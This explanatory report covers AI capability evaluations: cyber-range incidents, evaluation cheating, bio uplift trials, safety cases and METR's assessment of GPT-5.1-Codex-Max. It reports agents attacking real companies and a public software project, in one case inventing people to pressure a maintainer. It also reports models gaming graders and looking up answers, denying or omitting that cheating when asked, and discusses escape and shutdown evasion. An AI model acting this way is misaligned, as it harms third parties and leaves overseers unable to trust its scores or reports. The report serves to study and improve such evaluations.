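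In four of those runs, the fictional company that Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack shared its name with a real website. The model could not reach the simulated target, found the real company and took login details and several hundred rows of data. It recognised in every run that the system was real, but did not stop. In a separate incident, an unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic considers these incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, although the false statement in the prompt supports it.

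The AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' misuse filters. The institute's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge in July 2026, involving seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the most serious case, it tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of harm.

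Several of these incidents began with a test that was broken or seemed impossible. OpenAI's target had not started, Opus 4.7 could not reach its simulated company, and some of the institute's prompts wrongly led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. The institute thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards methods they are not supposed to use. This can't be the whole explanation, because some of its agents did the same when they had everything they needed. Evaluators still have reason to confirm that each task is solvable before running it, and the institute is now adding such checks.

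### Scores that come from shortcuts

A model can also get a good score without having the skill being tested and without leaving the test environment. Hamin and Edelman of CAISI call this "evaluation cheating" and define it by its effect on the measurement rather than the model's intentions. In late 2025 they described two forms. In solution contamination, the model finds information that gives away the answer. In grader gaming, it satisfies the scoring software without doing what the evaluators wanted.

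When CAISI searched its old records, it found three cases on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles from past competitions, in which GPT-5 had solved a puzzle by finding the flag or a published walkthrough online, and one in which o3 had done so. In another case, agents found a flag in a configuration file that the evaluators had left within reach.

The clearest case of models gaming the grader involved CVE-Bench, in which a model has to exploit a known flaw in a server. In some tasks, the scoring software checked only whether the server had stopped responding. Several models passed by overwhelming the server with data instead of using the flaw.

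Models cheated successfully in 0.3% of runs on Cybench and 4.8% of runs on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench. Both figures are minimums, because the search may have missed some cases. Attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and no guess was right.

The AI Security Institute found attempts to cheat in every model it examined in July 2026. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports attempts in 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Mythos Preview. More capable models did not consistently cheat more, which the institute takes as a sign that the details of training matter. Its staff read the transcripts behind every published capability result and believe no successful cheating has inflated those results.

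When a model passes some trials by taking a shortcut, evaluators can correct its score by blocking the shortcut and repeating those trials. Suppose a model passes 40 of 100 trials, but the evaluators discover that it looked up the answer in 12 of those 40. The score is 28% if they count the 12 as failures, or 32% (28 out of 88) if they discard them. Neither figure shows what the model could have done without looking, since it may well have been able to solve some of the 12. If the evaluators block the source of the answers and the model passes 6 of the 12 repeated trials, its score is 34%.

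### Shortcuts that reveal other abilities

A shortcut may also be evidence of a dangerous capability that the evaluators weren't testing for. OpenAI rated o1-preview's cyber risk as low, partly because the final version solved none of the college-level puzzles and 7.3% of the professional ones, even with 12 attempts at each. But a model from the same family noticed that its target was broken, found an open management system and used it to get the flag, which nobody would expect from such low scores. One run doesn't show how reliably the model could do this, but it gave OpenAI a reason to test for it.

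OpenAI also found that when o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini solved a puzzle, they usually used a shortcut that the contest organisers had not foreseen. In one puzzle, the organisers expected an advanced programming technique, but the model used a simple one. The result is still valid, because the model got past the protection and an attacker has no reason to prefer the harder method.

Strict scoring can hide some of a model's abilities. AgentCyberRange gives credit only for flaws on its list, and it checks that the agent attacked the right part of the application. During testing, GPT-5.5 found a previously unknown flaw that might let an attacker take control of ComfyUI, a popular program for building AI image-generation workflows. Liu and colleagues confirmed the flaw by hand, but it did not count toward the model's score of 16.1%. A new flaw in widely used software could matter more to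 a decision about releasing the model than several of the flaws on the list.

How much evaluators can learn from a shortcut depends on whether it would work outside the test. Downloading a published flag shows only that a model can search the web, and it wouldn't work against a real company, whose database password wouldn't appear in a published walkthrough. Overwhelming a server is a real attack, though a crude one that even the old GPT-4o managed in CAISI's tests. If the threat model concerns criminals who want to take a website offline, the evaluators should count it as a success, although it doesn't demonstrate the skill that CVE-Bench is supposed to measure.

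### Reviewing transcripts

Scoring software that checks for a flag can't distinguish an intended solution from a shortcut, so evaluators have to look at the transcript, which records the model's messages, its commands and their results. Because transcripts can run to dozens of pages, evaluators increasingly use language models to read them first.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system that uses models to look for cheating in evaluation transcripts. Each reviewing model receives the transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. Several models review each transcript, rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and identify the messages that support their judgement. CAISI counted an average rating of 5 or more as a detection, and people checked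 every apparent case of successful cheating.

The list of known shortcuts helps to correct the score. The form's "other" category, for behaviour outside the list, helps reviewers find abilities that nobody expected. Reviewers who have the intended solution can also find them by noticing when a model succeeds by a different route. A human expert then has to decide whether that route depended on a mistake in the test or would also work against a real target. Both can be true, as with o1-preview, because real companies also leave management systems open by mistake.

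Reviewers also need clear rules to judge against, and CAISI found that its own were poor. Its Cybench instructions did not forbid looking up flags. Its CVE-Bench instructions forbade looking up any further information, which ruled out reading the target's source code, a normal part of a security researcher's work. CAISI rewrote both sets of instructions, and its reviewing models then raised fewer false alarms. It suggests discarding the affected trials if cheating is rare and having the scoring system count them as failures if cheating is common.

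Asking a model whether it cheated is an unreliable way to find out. In the AI Security Institute's experiments, models asked about their attempted cheating described it as wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention it in their written reasoning either, and some considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. The institute therefore uses both staff review and an automated monitor that checks the model's actions as well as its reasoning. The monitor still misses some cases, and the institute expects more capable models to cheat in ways that are harder to detect.

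Transcript review can raise a score as well as lower it. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports refusals and faulty tool use in a review of 6,390 transcripts from safety tests. Under METR's guidelines, evaluators should correct such failures when the fix is easy, then repeat the trial.

Reading a transcript after a run can't undo what an agent did to somebody else's computer. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April 2026, and the company discovered it in late July. The AI Security Institute learned of its incident when general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving its network, up to three days after the first unsanctioned actions. The institute is now building monitors that watch each test live and can block actions outside the permitted scope. It will also require staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, which they previously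 left on by default in tests of this kind.

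## Actions that cannot be carried out in a test

On a cyber range, an agent can carry out a complete attack because the network belongs to the evaluators. Many other dangerous actions can't be tested this way. Evaluators can't let a model order restricted materials, empty a stranger's bank account or help a volunteer make a weapon, so they test substitutes that each cover only part of the harmful act. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra, who leads the American think tank's research on AI and biotechnology, says that the risk of a biological attack is really hard to test from end to end. Researchers therefore rely on "snapshots" of where a model might help.

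### Questions and plans

The simplest substitute is a set of questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, while the latest models scored 55% to 61%. A high score shows that a model has knowledge experts use in the laboratory and can apply it to a well-described problem. Beginners may not know which details to include in their description.

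According to METR (2026), companies could once help rule out risks by showing that their models did worse than experts on biology tests. Models now beat experts on most of these tests, so the scores no longer help rule out risks, and they don't show how much danger there is either.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces BioBasicsBench, a newer test with 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw data from routine experiments. Earlier tests often used charts and images selected for scientific papers, which leave out much of the ambiguity of daily laboratory work. A good score on the new test is better evidence that a model could work out what went wrong in an experiment, but someone else still has to do it and collect the data.

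Evaluators can also ask people to write a plan for an attack and have experts grade it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this kind that Amazon ran before a release. It covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most participants had taken a course in a relevant science but had not finished a degree in it. One group planned with a search engine, another with a model, and a third with a search engine on the first day before revising the plan with a model on the second. The experts judged each plan's accuracy and completeness and estimated its chance of success, without knowing which group had written it.

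Some plans written with the model's help received ratings equivalent to expert instruction, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material benefit from the model only for radiological weapons. The comparison between first and revised plans is harder to interpret because no group spent a second day revising without a model, so some of any improvement could have come from the extra day. A planning trial also can't show that a plan would work, because nobody attempts the attack and the experts' estimates are informed opinions.

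### Harmless procedures in place of dangerous ones

Evaluators can test whether something works physically by replacing a dangerous procedure with a harmless one that needs similar skills. To test whether models could improve laboratory techniques, OpenAI chose a common way of joining pieces of DNA, partly because the ingredients are well controlled and success is easy to measure. Success with a stand-in is better evidence of practical ability than a good written answer, but what it implies about the dangerous procedure depends on how similar the two are.

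In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose measuring that similarity. Researchers would describe many tasks along the same dimensions, then check whether performance on one predicts performance on others like it. As an example of an acceptable standard, they suggest that the prediction should explain more than a quarter of the variation in results, which could leave nearly three quarters unexplained. The method also can't check whether performance on the harmless tasks predicts performance on the harmful one, because nobody can ethically collect results for the latter.

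### Tools that only pretend to work

A simulated tool accepts a model's request and returns an invented result without affecting the real world. Suppose evaluators give an agent a simulated bank to test whether it could move stolen money. If the agent opens accounts and transfers the funds, they can conclude that it can plan the steps and fill in the forms correctly, but not that a real bank would have accepted the forms, unless the simulation includes realistic fraud checks.

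*PropensityBench* goes much further and puts the whole dangerous ability inside the tool. It has 6,648 simulated tools and 5,874 scenarios, each combining one of 979 situations with one of six kinds of pressure, such as a shortage of time or money. In each scenario, the model has a job to do, a safe tool and a harmful one. The safe tool returns an error even when the model uses it correctly. The harmful tool would finish the job, but the model has received an explicit warning about the consequences. The developers then increase the pressure and record whether the model uses the harmful tool.

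Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful tool 79.0% of the time under pressure. OpenAI's o4-mini chose it 15.8% of the time, but this rose to 59.3% when the harmful tools had innocent-sounding names, even though their functions and the warnings stayed the same.

These scores measure a model's inclination because it can make either choice just by sending a valid request. A model that knows nothing about chemistry can still call a tool described as doing the chemistry, so the 79.0% score doesn't show that Gemini could do any of the harmful things in the scenarios. The score is a reason to worry about what Gemini would do if it gained those abilities or were connected to software that had them.

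### Uplift and the comparison group

None of the substitutes so far shows how much a model would help a person who has to do physical work. Researchers measure this with an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the model and others attempt it without. If p₁ is the success rate with the model and p₀ is the success rate with ordinary resources, then:

uplift = p₁ − p₀

The result depends heavily on which resources count as ordinary. In the invented example below, 30% of novices complete a harmless laboratory task with a new model and an internet connection. The last column shows p₁ divided by p₀, which some researchers prefer.

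| What the comparison group has | Success rate (p₀) | Uplift in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A textbook | 5% | +25 | 6.0 |
| Internet search | 12% | +18 | 2.5 |
| Internet search and an older model that anyone can download | 24% | +6 | 1.25 |
| Internet search and a weekly hour with a laboratory technician | 33% | −3 | 0.9 |

The new model performs the same in every row. A company deciding whether to release it would want the third comparison, because people could keep using the older model either way. A government that wants to know how much AI as a whole has changed the danger needs the second. If evaluators used only the third, each new release could add 6 points without looking alarming, which is the problem Wallace and colleagues raised about gpt-oss.

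Vaccaro and colleagues favour the ratio because it allows comparisons between tasks with different kinds of score. But a ratio can make a tiny change look large. A rise in the success rate from 0.1% to 0.5% is a fivefold increase but adds less than half a point, while a rise from 20% to 60% is only threefold but adds 40 points. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues would treat as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. But the evidence may be weak, because if none of 20 people succeed without the model, researchers can say with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is below about 14%.

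They also recommend a third group of trials in which the model works alone, to show whether the person adds anything. This is easy to arrange for written questions, but the model cannot do the physical work of a laboratory experiment.

### The 2026 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They arranged for the models to run without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

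The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone on five tasks: measuring small amounts of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together, the tasks represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave goals and safety training but no instructions to participants, who had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

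The main measure was whether a participant completed the three middle tasks. Four of the 77 participants with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The measured uplift was −1.4 percentage points.

With so few successes, the uncertainty is large. Hong and colleagues give the ratio of the two success rates as 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have halved the success rate or doubled it. A standard calculation from the same counts puts the uplift between about −10 and +7 percentage points. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety.

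Still, the trial rules out some large effects. Its planners had assumed success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, a difference of almost 22 points, which lies far outside the interval. Experts and practised forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The interval also excludes a fivefold increase, which matters because forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought human-caused outbreaks would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found an increase that large.

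There were signs of a smaller benefit. Among people with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers designed this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main measure.

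Participants in the trial didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one continuous process, which are some of the hardest parts of a real attempt. Leaving these steps out probably raised both groups' success rates, and nobody knows how much a model would help with them.

### Written tests with models of the same period

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues measured uplift with several of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Their 57 participants were also novices in biology but worked entirely on computers, answering questions and doing design tasks for up to 13 hours. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The headline figure for this improvement, 4.16, is an odds ratio, which is slightly larger than the ratio of the percentages.

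| Task | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts without models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% | 5.2% | not tested |
| Growing cells in the laboratory (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% | not tested |
| Virology troubleshooting questions (Zhang and colleagues) | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Questions about human pathogens (Zhang and colleagues) | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |

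Novices using models outscored experts on both sets of questions but could not reliably do the laboratory work. An evaluator who had only the written results would probably have overestimated how much these models could help a novice.

Zhang and colleagues also give an example of how the comparison group changes the result. On one long virology task, novices scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups had received the published paper the task was based on. The researchers suspect this removed most of the advantage, because models might have helped mainly by finding and explaining that paper.

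### Why the results differ

The most familiar explanation is tacit knowledge, skill that people learn through practice and find hard to put into words. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been public for decades, but that carrying them out depends on touch, judgement and years of making mistakes under supervision. If so, a model that only produces text helps with the easier part. The trial somewhat supports this view. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that text can only describe.

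SecureBio's scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the term covers very different skills. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They believe the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. The trial also supports part of their argument. More than half of the novices without access to a model managed to grow cells, a task the planners had expected to be difficult because it depends on careful handling and a trained eye.

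Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the transcripts and notebooks for the DNA task with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND. Participants had to choose materials and a method before starting laboratory work on this task, and they could do this entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 77 participants with access to models as having requested the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones and then used those. Only 29 had both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt, and 12 of them completed the task.

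The success rate for the hands-on work could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56). The 41% may be an overestimate, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Even among these 29, more than half failed. Bad choices and difficulty with the physical work both seem to have stopped many people in this task.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models used in it would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A novice was unlikely to notice these errors, though an expert might have. But the models' mistakes can't fully explain the lack of uplift, because Hong and colleagues report that people without models requested the correct materials at about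 the same rate as those with them.

Participants may also have used the models badly. In the trial, 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, though a photo would have been an obvious way to ask about a strange-looking dish of cells. In the written tests, the best models working alone often beat novices using models, so people apparently missed or overruled correct answers. But heavier use of the models didn't predict success at growing cells, so using them more would not have been enough. One of the largest gains in the written study was on a DNA design task, where scores rose from 16.7% to 77.8%. The participants in that task could program, which may have helped them check a model's work.

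If the main obstacles were bad advice and users' inexperience with the models, uplift should grow, perhaps quickly, as models improve and people learn to use them, but if the main obstacle was hand skills, better text would change little. The reanalysis suggests that bad advice and inexperience mattered more than the original result implied, so the 2025 trial is a poor guide to what novices could do with the models of late 2026. It is also a poor guide to what trained biologists could do, because they could spot bad advice and already have the hand skills.

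Repeating the trial for every new model is impractical. METR, where one of the trial's senior authors works, says the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that companies released four new leading models while it was running. That author proposes running such trials about every six months and using the results to check the cheaper tests that companies run before each release. This would work only where a company can tighten its safeguards afterwards, which rules out open-weight models. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies. Some were developing shared libraries of tasks, which could make later trials easier to compare.

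### Robots and biological design software

A model can control a laboratory robot by writing code, so some tasks that would otherwise require a person's hand skills, such as moving liquid from one container to another, become actions the model can take itself. In the notation used earlier, the robot is another tool in T.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a harmless procedure and a low-cost robot that moves small amounts of liquid. Agents had a command line, web search and the manufacturer's simulator, and software scored the programs they wrote. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got full marks in all ten runs. Nine experts in biology and programming, working for up to five hours without AI, averaged 20%.

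The researchers then had an older model, o4-mini-high, write programs for a real robot. All three experiments produced the intended DNA. A person told the model where the materials were, ran its programs and copied any error messages back to it, but did not correct the code. The model did better with the real robot than in the simulated test, so the test had understated what it could do. Liu and colleagues think this is because the model didn't always check its work in the simulator, whereas in the laboratory it kept receiving error messages until the program ran.

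Running biological design software is a different kind of action. These programs are AI models that produce DNA, RNA or protein designs instead of text. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) mentions an experiment earlier that year in which scientists used AI to design entirely new viruses, which infect bacteria and not people. Such programs can be hard for beginners to find and operate. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) tested whether language models could do this for the user. Its findings suggest that they can lower the barriers to protein design by looking up information, identifying suitable software and running it. A language model with access to these programs may therefore produce designs it could not have worked out alone. Evaluators who leave the programs out will miss this added ability, just as they would miss an attack that depends on freely available hacking software.

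The most complete example so far is AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents take a request in ordinary language, plan the experiment and operate the instruments. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) notes that people still built the laboratory, prepared its materials, restocked it and dealt with some equipment failures. Its demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not cells or animals, and did not test whether a novice could use it for anything dangerous. But a person requesting an experiment there no longer needs the skills whose absence stopped most of the novices in the 2025 trial. The trial's success rates would therefore be the wrong starting point for assessing an attacker who could get access to such a laboratory, and a better test would let the agent operate the robot.

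## Arguing that the tested actions cover the dangerous ones

A model's poor results on hacking challenges and laboratory tasks don't by themselves show that it cannot help anyone cause a disaster, because every test replaces the real harm with something safer or cheaper. A developer who wants to draw that conclusion needs an argument connecting the test results to the real harm.

In engineering, a safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). For AI models, the simplest kind is an inability argument, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes as the claim that a system isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. A developer that can't make this claim has to argue that its safeguards would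 stop the model, or that the model can be trusted not to try.

### Five premises

Suppose a model fails a set of hacking tests, and its developer concludes that the model can't help a criminal gang break into a company. The conclusion follows only if all of these are true:

1. The tasks represent the path to harm, so a model that could carry out the real attack would also do well on them.
2. The tools and budget in the test match or exceed the gang's.
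3. The evaluators' elicitation was strong enough to come close to the best performance possible with those resources.
4. The model did not hold back.
5. Nothing relevant will change before the next test.

The argument can also be written as a chain of inequalities, using C for the highest success rate that any scaffold could reach. Let q be the gang's best possible success rate against a real company, s the measured score, and d an allowance for whatever the evaluators missed. Then:

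q ≤ C(gang's resources) ≤ C(evaluators' resources) ≤ s + d

Both values of C refer to the test tasks. The first inequality holds if those tasks are no harder than the real attack, and the second holds if the evaluators had at least the gang's resources. The third holds if d is large enough to cover weak elicitation, a model that held back, and bad luck in a small number of trials. If s is 10% and d is 15 percentage points, the gang succeeds at most 25% of the time. If any inequality fails, the chain gives no limit on q.

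### A template for cyberattack

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out a full inability argument for cyberattacks. The paper came from researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and what is now the UK's AI Security Institute. It starts with the claim that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and divides this claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence. It also lists defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence.

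The developer first separates conventional attacks from novel ones. Nobody can test for an attack that nobody has thought of, so for novel attacks the developer relies on monitoring and plans to revise the safety case or take the model offline. For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each combining an actor, a kind of attack and a target. In the worked example, someone with technical skills but no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer tests for this with two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. The developer considers the model safe if it can't raise this person's performance to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

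A model can help non-experts substantially without reaching that threshold. If non-experts score 10% alone and apprentices score 40%, a model that raised non-experts to 35% would more than triple their score but still count as providing no uplift. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their framework also needs to account for models that make attacks larger or more frequent without making the attacker more skilled.

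To show that the tasks represent the path to harm, the developer can consult experts and measure how well people at each skill level do on the tasks. This evidence is weak if evaluators under commercial pressure chose tasks that the model was bad at, or if governments have kept a method of attack secret. Goemans and colleagues also propose testing at least the "easiest" risk models, reasoning that a model that can't enable simple attacks is unlikely to enable difficult ones. This assumption is less safe for AI models than for people, because models' skills are much more uneven. For example, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but were significantly weaker at stealth and at anticipating an opponent.

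A developer can also argue indirectly that a model lacks a skill the harm requires. For manipulation, *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) suggests strategic planning and an understanding of other people's minds as such skills. This argument works only if the harm does require the skill. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case disputed that requirement, arguing that a model could cause severe harm without exceptional stealth.

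The tools in the test also have to match those the actor could use. Goemans and colleagues point out that someone with technical skills could build an agent that does more than they could do by chatting with the model. A study of people using a chatbot wouldn't measure what such an agent can do, so Goemans and colleagues want developers to consider automated tests as well and to justify their choice of tests with expert advice.

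For elicitation, they ask evaluators to keep improving the prompts, scaffold and training until no spurious failures remain and further work brings little gain, and then to have an independent reviewer read the records. But attackers may keep better techniques secret, and a government may have a private collection of software flaws that would make much better training data than the evaluators have. Evidence that the model did not hold back comes mainly from further training, which has the limits described earlier.

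The developer monitors both the model's use and the wider threat to support the premise that nothing relevant will change. Goemans and colleagues argue that this support could fail because harm may happen faster than anyone can respond, and because a company has strong incentives not to shut down a product.

Every time Goemans and colleagues divide a claim into parts, they have to assume that the parts cover the whole claim. Some of these assumptions have no supporting evidence, including the one that weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance are the only important ways to underestimate a model. They acknowledge this, and call uncertainty over completeness perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases.

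### How sure each premise has to be

The conclusion depends on every premise, so small doubts about each one add up. If the five premises are independent and each is 90% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only 59%.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) did this calculation for part of Goemans and colleagues' template. To be 95% confident in a conclusion that rested on seven components, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each. They doubt that developers can be that confident in judgements about the future, such as whether monitoring will keep up with attackers. The figures depend on the components being independent and all necessary. If several different kinds of evidence supported the same claim, each kind could be weaker.

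The paper also used 50 copies of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, to estimate how likely each of eight defeaters was to hold. Seven of the estimates fell between 62% and 73%. These figures are weak evidence about real safety cases, because the panel had been checked only on general forecasting questions, and the template is an outline with gaps that a developer would be expected to fill.

Barrett and colleagues give more useful advice when they recommend appointing people inside and outside the company to find flaws in the safety case. A developer building the case is trying to show that the model is safe, and may unintentionally choose tests that are unlikely to reveal a dangerous ability.

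### Limits on people and limits on the model

Goemans and colleagues' example is about a person misusing a model. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains why a different kind of evidence is needed when the danger comes from the model's own behaviour. Redwood is a non-profit that studies how to use AI systems safely when they may not be trustworthy.

Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what a human adversary could get from a model by prompting it, training it or building a scaffold. Evaluators act as the adversary and try to do at least as well. Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what the model might do on deployment inputs unlike those in the test, even if nobody is trying to misuse it.

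Suppose a company uses an agent to write software. To put an upper limit on the harm people could do with the agent, evaluators could try to make it write malware. Limiting the harm the agent might do on its own means considering months of ordinary work, during which some unusual input might lead it to insert a backdoor (a hidden way into the program). Evaluators can't reproduce every input in advance, but they can give the job to a version of the model that is trying to insert backdoors and count how many get past the company's checks. If this version is at least as dangerous as the agent could be in deployment, the count is an upper limit on how many backdoors the agent would get past those checks. Redwood calls this version a "bounding adversary".

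Whether a human team is a good stand-in for the people who might misuse a model depends mostly on how their labour and skill compare. Redwood imagines a team of 100 full-time contractors, which would probably outnumber all the lone terrorists likely to use the model and be more skilled. The same team would be a poor stand-in for a state with a larger staff and secret data.

It is harder to know whether a stand-in for the model is good enough, because no person might think of the model's best strategy. In one set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so training them to copy the experts could make them worse. A model might also recognise an anonymous writer from their style, which a tester in a hurry would be unlikely to try. Redwood worries more about such mundane failures than about a model cleverly resisting its training, and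 regards how well elicitation works as a messy empirical question.

A developer can therefore have good evidence that criminals can't get much help from a model but poor evidence about what the model might do by itself. METR faced the second, harder question when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming.

### METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In its November 2025 report, METR considered two ways AI might escape human control. It might speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, or it might get money and computers, keep them, and evade shutdown. Either could happen inside a company before release, so METR wanted a limit on both the model OpenAI had just made and what OpenAI might build over the next six months.

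METR gave the model software tasks and estimated its 50% time horizon, meaning the model would succeed at about half of the tasks that take a human that long. The estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. GPT-5's estimate was 2 hours 17 minutes, so the new model was in line with the trend.

To project this forward, METR resampled its data many times. Each sample gave a time horizon for the model and a growth rate for OpenAI's models. METR assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days earlier, so it started the projected growth from that date. It then took the 97.5th percentile of the projections for each future date. The result for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the current estimate. Because other reasonable methods gave somewhat different answers, METR used 20 hours as its upper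 limit.

Finally, METR compared that limit with the two harms. It judged that an agent that failed half of all 20-hour tasks could neither automate nearly all of the engineering at an AI company nor keep its computers running while the police and fraud investigators tried to stop it. This comparison relied on judgement because METR did not measure the time horizon at which either harm becomes possible.

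METR treated its benchmark results as a "rough upper-bound" on real-world ability because real work is messier than the benchmark tasks. It had seen agents solve hour-long programming problems but make disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine. A test score is normally a lower bound on what a model can do, since better elicitation could raise it, so METR's reasoning works if models lose more performance in real work than they would gain from better elicitation. That was plausible for the models of 2025, but it depends on experience with earlier models and could stop being true as agents get better at messy work.

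METR also checked how much its own choices affected the estimate.

| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Leaving out seven faulty tasks | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| Counting cheating as success | About 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Leaving out the faulty tasks and counting cheating as success | About 5 hours 15 minutes |
| OpenAI's Codex scaffold, on slightly different tasks | Under 1 hour |
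| Worst case projected for April 2026 | 13 hours 25 minutes |

The faulty tasks either had unclear instructions or assumed affordances that the agent didn't have. METR found them by reading only failed runs, so removing them was bound to raise the score. METR also gave the model up to 32 million tokens per attempt, the largest budget it had used so far, and saw only a modest benefit beyond 5 million.

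### What METR took on trust

METR could test its own scaffolds and budgets, but could not find out what other techniques or tools OpenAI had. It therefore sent the company a list of questions and based part of its conclusion on the answers. OpenAI said that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve the model's performance drastically, and that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities. It also said that the model did not perform critical safety work inside the company and could not carry out security-critical functions without some human oversight. METR took these answers as confirmation that it had not missed an important affordance or elicitation method, though it acknowledged that it had not verified them.

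OpenAI's assurances support the premises about tools and elicitation, where an outsider's evidence is weakest. But OpenAI could vouch only for techniques it knew about, and it had an interest in the result. It also had the right to review the report before publication, although METR says the review didn't change any conclusions. METR had about two weeks for the whole evaluation, and it learned two days before sending OpenAI a draft that a bug might have affected the model it was testing. METR would have had difficulty discovering a false assurance in that time.

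### When the tests become too easy

By the end of the six months, METR was running out of difficult tasks. In May 2026 it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The Decoder reports that the model scored at least 16 hours and that only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long.

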